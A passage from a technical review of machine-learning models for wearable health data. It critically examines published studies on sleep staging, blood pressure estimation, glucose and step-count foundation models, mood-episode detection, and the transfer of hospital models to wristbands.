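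| Network with Samba layers | Weak to moderate |
| Convolutional network | Not significant |
| Network with transformer layers | Not significant |

For the two simplest types, the gap accounts for roughly 19% to 37% of the variation in error between people. Noisy recordings were associated with error about as strongly as the gap was. Linear regression was also a poor model for this task. When the team trained it on everyone together, its systolic error averaged at least 13 mmHg, even for people in the training data.

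The transformer network, one of the two best types, showed no significant relation with the gap, but it also did worse on new people. Ha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of breadth in the training data. That may be right, but the data could lack variety in fingers and arteries just as easily as in blood pressures. The paper does not report a direct test of whether the range of pressures matters. Such a test would compare how well two models predict high pressures, one trained on the full range and the other on an equal amount of data from the same people with the high readings removed.

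The ring's data would be poor training data for a device meant for people with untreated hypertension. Systolic pressure averaged 128.6 mmHg with a standard deviation of 15.2, so a patient at 170 mmHg would be 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The models would have few examples near that pressure, and those would come from healthy young people during a maneuver.

Training on people with a wide range of blood pressures is also not enough for a model to track the effect of treatment. Suppose a developer records 1,000 people once each, with pressures from 100 to 180 mmHg. The model may learn that pulse waves typical of old, stiff arteries go with high pressure, which is true on average. If a drug then lowers a 70-year-old's pressure by 20 mmHg, much of that pattern may remain, and the estimate may hardly change. To learn how the pulse wave changes when pressure falls, the model needs recordings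 of the same people at different pressures. Ha and colleagues' maneuvers provide these, but each lasts 20 seconds, and a brief reflex may change the pulse wave quite differently from weeks on a drug that relaxes the arteries.

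## Sleep staging with one cohort, several cohorts and medicated patients

When developers pool recordings from several hospitals, they get both more data and more varied data, so it is hard to tell which improves a model. Sleep researchers have enough labeled recordings to separate the two effects. In one large experiment with 500 training recordings, accuracy rose from 0.788 to 0.821 as the number of sources went from two to four. Nearly all of that gain came from including the sources that supplied most of the test recordings, and the number of sources by itself made almost no difference. The experiment used laboratory signals. Studies of pulse-based models are smaller and show moderate losses of accuracy in most patients, but a large loss in patients with a disorder that disrupts dreaming sleep.

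### How technicians and wearables identify sleep stages

Sleepers alternate between rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when vivid dreams typically occur, and three stages of non-REM sleep: N1 and N2 (light sleep) and N3 (deep sleep). In a sleep laboratory, polysomnography records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tension overnight. A technician then labels each 30-second segment as wake or one of the four stages. The labels depend partly on which scoring rules the technician uses. *A deep transfer learning approach for wearable sleep stage classification with photoplethysmography* (Radha, Fonseca and colleagues, 2021) shows one night on which the old and new rules disagree for 59 minutes.

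A wristband cannot measure brain activity, so it estimates sleep stages from pulse and movement. According to *Transforming Sleep Monitoring*, heart rate falls as non-REM sleep deepens and rises abruptly in REM sleep. *Wearable Sleep-Stage Classification* explains that movement helps distinguish sleep from wakefulness but gives little information about sleep stage. Most wearable models combine N1 and N2 into one "light" stage.

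Researchers usually score these models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model agrees with the technician 77% of the time and would agree 36% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.77 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.64. Consumer devices often do worse. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reports kappas from 0.21 to 0.53.

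### More recordings or more sources

*Automatic sleep stage classification with deep residual networks in a mixed-cohort setting* (Olesen, Jennum and colleagues, 2020) used about 15,700 overnight recordings from five cohorts (groups of people recorded for different studies). The Sleep Heart Health Study of Americans over 40 and the MrOS study of older American men were much larger than the other three. Those were government workers in Wisconsin, patients at Stanford's sleep clinic and a small group in Coimbra, Portugal, most of whom had sleep disorders.

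The team trained a neural network on brain, eye and chin-muscle signals to identify all five classes. They tested every version on the same 1,584 recordings, from people not in the training data. In one experiment they varied the amount of training data drawn from all five cohorts, and in another they trained on each cohort alone. The table compares the two experiments. The numbers of recordings are estimates from the published percentages and group sizes.

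| Recordings from all five cohorts | Accuracy | Nearest single cohort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.782 | | |
| 68 | 0.804 | Coimbra (at most 74) | 0.676 |
| 137 | 0.824 | | |
| 680 | 0.841 | Stanford (670) | 0.773 |
| 1,370 | 0.850 | Wisconsin (2,100) | 0.763 |
| 3,420 | 0.858 | MrOS (3,500) | 0.826 |
| 6,840 | 0.860 | Sleep Heart Health Study (7,400) | 0.837 |
| 13,700 | 0.869 | | |

Adding recordings helped most when the training set was small. Going from 34 to 137 recordings added 4 points, while going from 6,840 to 13,700 added less than 1. Training on a mix of cohorts beat training on a single cohort of similar or larger size in every comparison, by 2 to 13 points.

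The test recordings came from the same five cohorts as the mixed training data, which weakens this result as evidence for variety. If the team drew the mixed training data at random, it contained the cohorts in about the same proportions as the test set, so the benefit may have come partly from that match. A model trained on one cohort was tested mostly on people from the other four, unless that cohort was the Sleep Heart Health Study, which supplied just over half of the test set.

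#### Which cohorts, not how many

Olesen and colleagues then fixed the training data at 500 recordings and trained a model on every possible combination of two, three and four cohorts. Average accuracy was 0.788 with two cohorts, 0.808 with three and 0.821 with four. They conclude that developers should use as many sources as possible, although they call the increase in accuracy non-significant in their discussion.

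The averages don't show that the mix of training cohorts changes along with their number. The Sleep Heart Health Study and MrOS supplied 77% of the test recordings. Only one of the ten pairs of cohorts includes both, but three of the five sets of four do. Grouping the published results by whether the training data included these two cohorts removes most of the trend.

| Large cohorts in the training data | Two cohorts | Three cohorts | Four cohorts |
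|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.741 | 0.755 | |
| MrOS only | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.794 |
| Sleep Heart Health Study only | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.819 |
| Both | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| All combinations | 0.788 | 0.808 | 0.821 |

Accuracy hardly changes across any row except the last. Within each column, it is 8 or 9 points higher for "both" than for "neither" where the two can be compared. If each row had a single constant accuracy, the changing mix of combinations alone would produce averages of 0.790, 0.807 and 0.821, almost exactly the published figures.

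Which cohorts the recordings came from could also matter more than how many there were. Training on the 137 recordings from all five cohorts gave an accuracy of 0.824, compared with 0.755 for 500 recordings from Wisconsin, Stanford and Coimbra.

Adding cohorts did no harm either. Accuracy stayed the same even though each of the two large cohorts supplied only 125 recordings to the four-cohort models, compared with 250 to the two-cohort model. The extra cohorts may have improved accuracy for patients from those cohorts without visibly changing the average. Stanford and Coimbra together made up only 8% of the test set, so a 10-point improvement on both would have raised overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

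#### Cohorts absent from the training data

A developer usually wants to know how well a model will work at a hospital that supplied no training data. Olesen and colleagues measured this by training on four cohorts and testing on the fifth. For three of the five cohorts, they also report a result from training on just one other cohort.

| Tested on | Trained on one other cohort | Trained on all four others |
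|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.721 (Sleep Heart Health Study) | 0.793 |
| Coimbra | 0.704 (Stanford) | 0.749 |
| Wisconsin | 0.824 (Stanford) | 0.826 |

Training on four cohorts raised accuracy at Stanford by 7 points. It also nearly doubled the amount of data, but a similar doubling in the mixed experiment added less than 1 point, so the variety of cohorts probably explains most of the gain. The first two rows may exaggerate the typical benefit, because the paper describes their one-cohort results as the worst for those training cohorts.

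On recordings from Wisconsin, a model trained on about 670 recordings from Stanford did as well as one trained on more than 11,000 from four cohorts, so one suitable source can be enough. When developers do not know which source will suit a new hospital, training on several makes it more likely that they include a suitable one.

### Pulse recordings from new clinics

In *SleepPPG-Net2*, Attia, Shani Hershkovich and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test with pulse signals, mostly from fingertip sensors. Their earlier model learned from pulse recordings from one cohort, MESA, a study of about 2,000 mostly older Americans. For the new version, they added other cohorts to the training data but always left out the one used for testing. The table shows the median kappa for four-class sleep staging.

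| Tested on | MESA only | Several cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| MESA, people left out of training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Members of Cleveland families | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patients with severe sleep apnea and obesity | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Patients with probable sleep apnea | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Tel Aviv clinic, with and without apnea | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Parma clinic, various sleep disorders | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The gains were largest in the cohorts where the earlier model did worst. The added cohorts increased the amount of data by about a quarter at most, which is unlikely to explain a gain of 5 to 9 points. But the team also added a network layer that imitates differences between datasets during training. They do not report results for the added cohorts without this layer, which may account for some of the improvement.

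The average error in total sleep time fell from 28 to 24 minutes across all the test sets, a modest difference for a user.

In these results and those of Olesen and colleagues, when the amount of data was fixed, the number of sources mattered little compared with whether the training data included people like those in the test. Using several sources does seem to help with entirely new cohorts, but neither team measured that benefit with the amount of data held constant.

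### Patients with sleep disorders

Most consumer sleep trackers are trained on people with healthy sleep, according to *Deconstructing Commercial Wearable Technology*. Researchers also tend to test them on healthy people. Most of the validation studies in the review *Evaluating reliability in wearable devices for sleep staging* (25) recorded only healthy people.

MESA includes people with sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens, but the model trained on it still lost between 7 and 26 points of kappa in the four clinical cohorts. The cohorts also differed in ways other than disease. The Parma recordings, for example, were among the oldest and used the older scoring rules. In the combined data, Attia and colleagues found that agreement was lower in people with more severe apnea, in older people and in men, after adjusting for the other factors.

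The clearest failure involved REM sleep behavior disorder. Most people's muscles are almost completely relaxed in REM sleep, but people with this disorder act out their dreams. In 16 such patients from Parma, the new model labeled 44% of REM sleep as wakefulness, compared with under 3% in each of the other cohorts.

Attia and colleagues suggest that the disorder alters the pulse by affecting the nerves that control the heart and blood vessels. Movement could also have disturbed the pulse signal. In either case, the model had little chance to learn the pattern, because the other cohorts contained few people with the disorder.

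#### Training on healthy people and patients together

Fonseca, Ross and colleagues (2023) used pooled training in *A computationally efficient algorithm for wearable sleep staging in clinical populations*. Their 819 training participants included healthy people and patients with many conditions, including sleep apnea, depression and Parkinson's disease. Some training recordings had heartbeats from chest electrodes instead of a wristband, but all 394 test recordings came from the wrist.

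| Condition | Recordings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No sleep disorder | 143 | 0.657 |
| Sleep apnea and related breathing disorders | 120 | 0.621 |
| Insomnia | 75 | 0.625 |
| Movement disorders during sleep | 29 | 0.591 |
| REM sleep disorders | 10 | 0.595 |
| Sleepwalking and other non-REM disorders | 15 | 0.690 |

No patient group was more than 7 points below the people without a sleep disorder, and no group differed significantly from the other participants after correction for multiple tests. This is encouraging for apnea and insomnia, but the REM group is too small to rule out a serious loss. REM sleep also made up only 15% of the test data, so a model could mislabel much of it and still have a reasonably good kappa for the whole night.

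Fonseca and colleagues showed that one pooled model can work for many patients. Their study does not show how much the patients' data contributed to that result, because they did not train a comparison model on healthy people alone and most of the test patients came from the same clinic as a large part of the training data.

More recent results are less favorable for wristbands. Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home*, cite a test on DREAMT, a set of 100 recordings from people with various sleep disorders who wore the Empatica E4. Attia and colleagues' model, first trained on MESA, reached a kappa of only 0.426 even after fine-tuning, and the best model reached 0.553. Both models had the easier task of distinguishing only wake, REM and non-REM sleep. The sensor was also on the wrist instead of the finger, so the patients'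 disorders cannot account for the whole drop.

#### Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, a difference between patients and controls is not enough to show that a model works. *Quantification Analysis of Sleep Based on Smartwatch Sensors for Parkinson's Disease* reports that a smartwatch method detected abnormal REM sleep for 3.8% of the time in 20 patients and 1.6% in 18 controls (p = 0.04). The difference may be real, because REM sleep behavior disorder is associated with Parkinson's, but a method that made more mistakes in patients could produce the same result. Only a comparison with polysomnography in the same patients can distinguish the two explanations.

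### Drugs that affect the heart or sleep

Beta-blockers directly affect the signals that a wristband uses to estimate sleep stages. *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* describes trials in which the drugs increased the variation in time between heartbeats in people with coronary disease or heart failure. In the stress experiments, a single dose of propranolol also flattened the rise in heart rate. If beta-blockers also reduced the abrupt rises in heart rate during REM sleep, a model might mistake REM for non-REM sleep, which would be a link shift.

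Many antidepressants reduce the amount of REM sleep, which is a frequency shift. A model trained on people with typical amounts of REM could then overestimate it, even if the drug did not change the pulse.

*Performance of cardiorespiratory-based sleep staging in patients using beta blockers* (2024) points out that good results in patients with sleep disorders do not show whether a model works in people taking beta blockers. Fonseca and colleagues tested whether six factors, including age, weight and apnea severity, explained differences in kappa, and only age was significant. They did not test medication.

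*From Pulses to Sleep Stages* describes a model that classifies four sleep stages from the time between heartbeats. The model was still accurate in people taking drugs that affect the heart or mind, but because this result covers a broad range of drugs, accuracy could be lower with a particular one.

People who take beta-blockers tend to be older and to have heart disease, so a fair test would record the same patients with and without the drug, as in the Parkinson's experiments.

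### Fine-tuning on 13 people with insomnia

Davidson and colleagues measured what a small amount of patient data adds to a network trained on more than 10,000 laboratory recordings from seven databases. They recorded people with insomnia and depressive symptoms at home, during a treatment that restricts time in bed. Participants wore a chest patch that measured heartbeat and movement, and the team also extracted breathing from its recordings. No participants took drugs that could affect their sleep, but the team did not exclude people on heart medication.

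The analysis covered 105 nights from 13 people. For each test participant, the team fine-tuned the network on ten of the others and used the remaining two to decide when to stop training. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 77.1%, and kappa from 0.554 to 0.679. Results also varied less between participants, with the standard deviation falling from 11.3 to 5.9 points.

Most of this gain probably came from adapting the network to a different electrode position rather than to insomnia. The home recordings used a forehead electrode, where the slow brain waves of deep sleep look larger than at the central electrodes in the original training data. The expert therefore labeled more of the night as deep sleep. Before fine-tuning, the network recognized 40% of this deep sleep and classified most of the rest as light sleep. After fine-tuning, it recognized 75%.

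Deep sleep made up 36% of the usable labels, so this improvement alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 12 points. The actual gain was 9 points because the network got worse at recognizing light sleep. Fine-tuning mainly changed where the network drew the boundary between light and deep sleep, much as it fitted the freezing detector to Stanford's definition of an episode. The network's estimates of total sleep time, which do not depend on that boundary, were about as good after fine-tuning as before.

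Fine-tuning can improve accuracy substantially without any patient data. Radha and colleagues took a network trained on chest-electrode recordings and fine-tuned it on wrist pulse signals from 60 healthy people. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.4%, while a network trained only on the wrist data reached 69.8%. To find out whether the insomnia patients' data mattered, Davidson and colleagues would need to fine-tune a second network on data from healthy people wearing the same patch and forehead electrode, then test both networks on the patients.

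## Systems built mainly on healthy people's recordings

Fine-tuning a sleep model on recordings from 60 healthy people made it more accurate on a wristband, so such recordings can help adapt a model to a new sensor. Earlier experiments trained stress detectors on healthy controls alone and used controls to count false tremor alarms. Developers can use healthy people's recordings in three further ways, each of which requires something different from patients.

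| Use of healthy people's recordings | What patients must still provide |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a network before fitting it to patients | Labeled recordings to fit the final model, and others to test it |
| Aligning signals from a new device or setting with the old ones | Labeled cases from the old setting for training, and from the new one for testing |
| Defining normal, so that a model can measure how far a patient departs from it | No training data, but clinical scores to show that the departure reflects illness |

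There is little evidence yet that pretraining on healthy people can replace patients' data. Of the three pretrained systems below, only the one for mood disorders was compared with training on patients alone. Pretraining raised its accuracy by 6 points, but by less than 2 points without recordings from the patients' own clinic.

### Glucose patterns from people without diabetes

A foundation model is a network that developers pretrain once on a large dataset and then reuse for many tasks. GluFormer is a foundation model for glucose sensor data. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues pretrained it on more than 10 million readings from 10,812 adults in Israel, most of them without diabetes (*From Glucose Patterns to Health Outcomes*, 2024; journal version, *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data*, 2026).

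The system works in four steps:

1. It rounds each glucose reading to one of 460 levels between 40 and 500 mg/dL.
2. The network learns to predict the next level from the ones before it, which requires no medical labels.
3. For a new person, the network converts each reading, together with the readings before it, into 1,024 numbers. The system keeps the highest value of each number across the whole recording as a summary of that person.
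4. Researchers take patients whose clinical results they already know and fit a linear formula that predicts a result from the summary. They use ridge regression, which keeps the formula's weights small to reduce overfitting.

The first three steps can rely on data from healthy people, but the fourth needs labeled data from each patient group and a separate formula for each clinical measure.

About 300 of the 460 levels are above 200 mg/dL, which the people in the pretraining data rarely reached. The network starts with no information about the order of the levels, so it must learn from examples that 350 is close to 360. People without diabetes provide few examples at these levels, just as the healthy volunteers for the blood pressure ring provided few examples of very high pressure.

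GluFormer, though trained mainly on healthy people's recordings, seems to work at least partly for people with type 2 diabetes. It generated artificial glucose recordings for 23 of them, and measures such as average glucose and time spent in the normal range all had correlations above 0.8 with those from the real recordings. In several other groups outside the training data, however, the generated recordings matched people's short-term glucose swings less well.

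#### Results in patients

Lutsker and colleagues tested GluFormer on 19 outside cohorts with 6,044 people. Some had type 1 or type 2 diabetes, and others had gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy. They compared GluFormer with the Glucose Management Indicator (GMI), a formula that uses average glucose to estimate HbA1c, a blood test of glucose levels over the past few months. The table shows correlations between predicted and measured values.

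| Group | Measure | GluFormer | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational diabetes | Hemoglobin | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Gestational diabetes | Platelet count | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Breast cancer survivors | Albumin | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Breast cancer survivors | Creatinine | 0.12 | 0.02 |

GluFormer does better in every row, but the correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18% of the variation between patients, and one of 0.12 for about 1%. The creatinine result comes from 200 breast cancer survivors, so its confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.25, which includes zero.

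GMI is also a weak baseline for these measures, because it is a single number meant to estimate HbA1c and there was little reason to expect it to predict platelet counts. GluFormer's advantage was less reliable on measures closely related to diabetes, where the team acknowledges that it sometimes struggled to beat traditional glucose statistics. It did not beat GMI at predicting HbA1c four years ahead.

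The published p-values, mostly below 0.001, give little evidence about whether the advantage would hold in other patients. They appear to come from comparing ten reruns of each method with different random seeds. In such a comparison, a small gap that is the same in every rerun looks highly significant, even if it depends on which patients took part.

#### Predicting who will get worse

The paper's most striking results are weak evidence about transfer from healthy people to patients, because they come from people who mostly did not have diabetes. In one analysis, the team ranked 337 people with prediabetes (HbA1c between 5.7% and 6.4%) by the HbA1c that GluFormer predicted from their glucose recordings. Two years later, measured HbA1c had risen by 0.18 percentage points in the top quarter and fallen by 0.13 in the bottom quarter. Ranking the same people by their first blood test showed no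 significant difference.

This comparison favors GluFormer because of regression to the mean. Some people score high on a blood test partly by chance and score lower the next time. Ranking people by the first test puts many of them in the top quarter, where their later fall offsets real increases in others. GluFormer's estimate comes from separate sensor data, so it does not share the first test's chance error. A second blood test taken in the same week would have had the same advantage.

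In another analysis, the team followed 580 adults for 12 years. The quarter with the highest GluFormer predictions accounted for 66% of new diabetes cases, and the lowest quarter for 7%. HbA1c, a blood test doctors use to diagnose diabetes, did not separate people who later developed the disease from those who did not. That is surprising, and it makes replication in another cohort especially important.

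#### Would patients' data have been better?

Neither GluFormer's results in patients nor its comparison with GMI shows whether healthy people were a good choice for pretraining. To find out, researchers would need to pretrain one version of the network on data from people without diabetes and another on the same amount of data from people with diabetes, then fit both to the same labeled patients.

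Li, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled comparison in *GlucoFM*, but they compare network designs rather than groups of people. They pretrained their newer model on recordings from 477 people in five cohorts, one of them made up of people with type 2 diabetes. They retrained GluFormer on the same recordings because its original weights were not publicly available. Across seven classification tasks, GlucoFM beat the best earlier glucose model by an average of 4.1 points on PR-AUC, a score that is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms.

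The retrained GluFormer learned from 109,066 hours of recordings, only about 4% of the amount in the original. The result is therefore evidence about how the two designs compare on a small dataset. It can't be used to judge the original GluFormer or to conclude that 477 varied people are better than 10,812 mostly healthy ones.

Patients' glucose data are also less scarce than the recordings in most other fields covered here, because many people with diabetes wear a sensor as part of their treatment. Johns Hopkins University describes a model that Junjie Luo and colleagues pretrained on 15.96 million readings from 592 people with diabetes. GluFormer had fewer readings, from 18 times as many people. *A pretrained transformer model for decoding individual glucose dynamics* used a mixed sample of 964 people from 11 Chinese hospitals, 450 of whom had normal glucose tolerance. Since patient data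 are available, pretraining a glucose model on healthy people is justified only if it gives better results.

### Step counts from a national survey

StepFM is a foundation model that uses only step counts, which phones and most wearables record. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, pretrained it on data from about 14,000 people in NHANES, a US national health survey, who wore a wrist accelerometer for a week. The sample represents the general population, so it includes people with heart disease, diabetes and other conditions. The network learned to predict the next hour's steps and to estimate statistics such as how much of the day a person was inactive.

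The team then froze the network and trained a small classifier on top of it for each of 21 conditions, with labels taken from the survey's health questionnaires. Their simplest baseline was logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on 99 hand-made statistics of the same step counts. The table shows the AUROC for five of the conditions and the average across all 21.

| Condition | StepFM | Logistic regression | Gain |
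|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.799 | 0.731 | 0.068 |
| Depression | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.045 |
| Stroke | 0.828 | 0.785 | 0.043 |
| Coronary disease | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.010 |
| Arthritis | 0.734 | 0.729 | 0.004 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.025 |

An average gain of 2.5 points is small for a network pretrained on 141 million minutes of data. The largest gain, for emphysema, is also one of the least certain, because only 1% of the sample, about 140 people, had the condition. Logistic regression did better on average than four of the five other pretrained models and almost matched the fifth, so pretraining alone does not guarantee an improvement.

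The test participants came from the same survey as the pretraining data, and the paper describes no step that kept them out of pretraining. The network was not trained on their diagnoses, but it may have learned patterns specific to their recordings. Logistic regression could not have learned these patterns, so part of the 2.5-point difference could come from this overlap.

Age may explain many of the scores. Older people tend to walk less and are more likely to have heart disease, arthritis or cancer. A model could therefore reach a respectable AUROC by estimating a person's age from their steps, without detecting any disease. A baseline that uses only age and sex would show how much the step counts add, but the paper doesn't report one.

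#### Three outside datasets

The team also tested StepFM on datasets from outside the pretraining sample. For each dataset, they trained new classifiers on its labels.

| Dataset | People | StepFM, average AUROC | Best other pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier round of the US survey, sensor at the waist | 7,455 | 0.684 | 0.664 |
| Swiss patients with multiple sclerosis, Fitbit | 44 | 0.777 | 0.677 |
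| UK study of aging, hourly step counts | 72 | 0.682 | 0.667 |

The Swiss result is the most relevant to applying a model trained on a general sample to patients. StepFM's AUROC was 0.889 for disability and 0.664 for fatigue. This is encouraging, but disability in multiple sclerosis often affects walking, so a simple daily step total might have done nearly as well. Wu and colleagues do not report logistic regression results for any of the outside datasets, although it was the second-best method on several conditions in the main test.

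In the UK data, StepFM's small advantage over the only other model tested came entirely from one of the eight tasks, anxiety, where it scored 0.789 against 0.623. Its average over the other seven tasks was slightly lower than the other model's, at 0.667 against 0.674. Both models did slightly worse than guessing on cognitive impairment.

#### How few labels are enough

Pretraining is most valuable if it lets developers manage with few labeled patients. On average, StepFM needed only 30% of the national survey's labels to reach an AUROC of 0.726, close to its final 0.732. But that is still thousands of people, far more than most patient studies in this field can recruit.

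The average also hides conditions that needed many more labels. For gout, the AUROC was 0.436 with 10% of the labels, worse than guessing, and 0.749 with all of them. The pretrained network had no usable signal of gout that a few examples could bring out. Wu and colleagues did not train the same network from scratch on patients alone, so the number of labels that pretraining saves is unknown.

### Detecting mood episodes

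*Wearable Data From Subjects Playing Super Mario, Taking University Exams* (Corponi, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared pretraining with training on patients alone. The researchers recorded 64 patients with bipolar disorder or major depression at a Barcelona hospital. Half were in an acute episode of depression, mania or both, and half had been stable for at least eight weeks. Each wore an Empatica E4, the wristband also used in the methadone study, for about 48 hours. The task was to tell from about eight and a half minutes of data whether the wearer was in an acute episode.

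For pretraining, the team collected about 6,254 hours of waking data from 252 people other than the patients. Eleven public datasets covered 161 of these people, including nurses at work, students in class and people playing a video game. The other 91 came from the same hospital study as the patients.

In the more successful pretraining task, the software blanked out 15% of each signal in segments averaging three seconds, and the network learned to reconstruct the missing parts. In the other task, the network learned to recognize distortions such as added noise or stretching in time. The team then fine-tuned the network on the patients' labeled recordings.

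| Training | Segments classified correctly | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patients only, XGBoost | 72.0% | 53 of 64 |
| Patients only, neural network | 75.4% | 52 of 64 |
| Pretrained by filling gaps, patients' recordings only | 74.2% | 53 of 64 |
| Pretrained by recognizing distortions, everyone's recordings | 75.7% | 54 of 64 |
| Pretrained by filling gaps, everyone's recordings | 81.2% | 58 of 64 |

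The third row is a control in which the network did the gap-filling exercise on the patients' own training data, without the 252 other people, and did not improve. The improvement in the last row therefore came from the additional recordings rather than from the exercise alone. The exercise mattered too, because training the network to recognize distortions in the same recordings added almost nothing.

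#### Which recordings helped

The additional people were not all healthy. The 91 from the hospital study, who supplied 34% of the pretraining data, included people with schizophrenia or a substance use disorder as well as healthy controls. Another 12% came from a study of alcohol relapse, so nearly half of the data came from groups that included people with psychiatric or addiction problems.

The team repeated the pretraining, leaving out a different dataset each time. Leaving out the 91 people from the hospital study lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, to 76.9%. That is only about 1.6 points better than training on patients alone, and this gain is the best available estimate of what the public recordings contributed by themselves. Leaving out the recordings of students in class, which made up 18% of the data, lowered accuracy by about the same amount (4.4 points).

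None of these single-dataset changes was significant when the team compared results patient by patient, so the ranking of the datasets is uncertain. The three activities in the paper's title contributed little to the result. Recordings of video games, exams and exercise together made up less than 1% of the pretraining data, and leaving out any one of the three slightly increased the share of segments classified correctly.

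The amount of data seems to have mattered more. With 40% of the additional recordings, accuracy was 75.2%, no better than without pretraining, so a small collection of other people's recordings would evidently have helped little here. Accuracy rose to 79.1% with 60% of the recordings and to 81.0% with 80%.

#### Tested on the same patients

The accuracy figures do not apply to new patients. Corponi and colleagues used the first 70% of each patient's recording for training and the last 15% for testing. Each patient had the same label throughout, so the model may have identified the person instead of the mood. Pretraining on many people might make the model better at telling individuals apart, because it exposes the model to more variety.

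The team chose this design because models for mood disorders still generalize poorly to new people. The design resembles a service that collects labeled data from each patient before monitoring begins. But such a service would need to recognize when a stable patient becomes ill, and no patient in the analysis was recorded in both states. To test this, researchers would have to record each patient in both states or leave whole patients out of training.

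### From hospital monitors to wristbands

Healthy people's data can also help when an existing model is used with a new device that produces different signals. At the start of an epidemic, nobody has wearable recordings from people with the new disease. In *An infection prediction model developed from inpatient data*, Feng, Mariani and colleagues (2024) therefore took a pre-COVID-19 model that predicted hospital-acquired infections and applied it to US military personnel wearing commercial devices.

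When applied directly, the model detected COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.52, almost the same as guessing. The team then controlled for the wearers' circumstances and transformed the wearable signals, learning the transformation from a small set of healthy wearers' recordings. AUROC rose to 0.74, and the model detected infections an average of two days before a diagnostic test.

#### How an alignment can help

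A simple invented example shows how healthy people's data can rescue such a model. Suppose the hospital model flags an infection whenever resting heart rate is above 90. Uninfected hospital patients average 80 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 10, and healthy wearers average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. To align the signals, the software expresses each wearer's heart rate x on the hospital scale:

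aligned rate = 80 + 10 × (x − 60) / 5

| Wearer | Measured heart rate | Flagged before alignment | Aligned heart rate | Flagged after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | No | 74 | No |
| Healthy | 62 | No | 84 | No |
| Infected | 64 | No | 88 | No |
| Infected | 67 | No | 94 | Yes |

Before alignment, the model makes the same prediction for everyone, so its AUROC is 0.5. Afterward, it detects one of the two infections without a false alarm, and its AUROC is 0.75. The calculation uses the average and spread from healthy wearers, so it needs no data from infected ones.

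The circumstances of a measurement also matter. Hospital patients spend most of the day in bed, so a fast pulse can suggest infection. In a wearer going about daily life, it can simply mean exercise, and rescaling would not distinguish the two. The improvement from 0.52 to 0.74 reflects both the controls for circumstances and the transformation, so it does not measure how much the healthy wearers' recordings contributed.

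An independent group also needs to confirm the result. Six of the seven researchers were current or former employees of Philips, which makes patient monitors, and the US Department of Defense funded the work. The wearable data and one of the two hospital datasets are not public, which makes the study hard to reproduce. Military personnel are probably fitter than most people, so a transformation learned from them might not suit older wearers.

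#### What healthy wearers cannot reveal

The alignment in the example corrects a signal shift. It assumes that an infection raises heart rate by the same number of standard deviations in a wearer as in a hospital patient. If the rise is smaller in wearers, there is also a link shift. Detecting it requires recordings of infected wearers, because recordings of healthy people contain no sign of it.

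Link shifts seem to be common in this kind of model. In *A Cross-Study Analysis of Wearable Datasets*, Kasl, Soltani and colleagues (2024) compared four studies, each with thousands of wearable users. They trained a widely used type of model to predict a positive test for a respiratory virus, flu symptoms or fever symptoms. For each outcome, most models did worse on the other studies' data than on data from the study they were trained on. The team attributed most of the change in performance to link shifts.

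In one analysis, the same statistical method led to conflicting conclusions about how resting heart rate changes with age, depending on the dataset. Even a large group of wearers may therefore be a poor guide to what is normal in another large group.

The relationship between heart rate and fever may differ between studies partly because of how fevers are labeled. One person reports a fever after feeling warm, and another only after using a thermometer, so studies with different instructions could label the same heart rate differently. Detectors for freezing of gait had a similar problem at Stanford, where experts used a broader definition of an episode.

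The two studies are compatible. Moving from hospital monitors to wristbands changes the device, the activity and the typical heart rate at once, so an alignment has a large signal shift to correct. Kasl and colleagues compared only wearable datasets, where the signals themselves may account for less of the difference. An alignment learned from healthy people is therefore more promising for a large change of equipment than for a move from one group of wearers to another.

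### Uncertainty as a measure of impairment

Models trained on healthy people become less reliable as patients' movements become more impaired. In the stroke experiment with mobile phones, this made the model misjudge how active patients were. Yu, Kaku and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying impairment and disease severity using AI models trained on healthy subjects*, used the same effect to measure impairment. Their COBRA score (Confidence-Based Characterization of Anomalies) is lower when a model is less confident in its classification of a patient's arm movements.

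Clinicians usually measure arm impairment after a stroke with the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, which is scored from 0 to 66, with 66 meaning no impairment. A trained assessor needs 30 to 45 minutes to complete it in person, so patients cannot have it often. Software can calculate the COBRA score in less than a minute after a patient has done some everyday tasks while wearing sensors.

#### Calculating the score

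Yu and colleagues trained a network on more than 6 million labeled examples from only 25 healthy people, who wore nine motion sensors on the upper body during rehabilitation activities such as moving objects on a table, combing their hair and putting on glasses. The network learned to assign each moment to one of five classes: reaching for an object, moving the hand toward it without touching it, carrying it, holding it still, or resting.

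For each moment j in a new person's recording, the network gives a probability to each of the five classes. Its confidence cⱼ is the highest of the five. The score is the average confidence over the set J of moments that the network assigns to one of the three moving classes:

COBRA = (1/|J|) × Σ cⱼ, summed over the moments j in J

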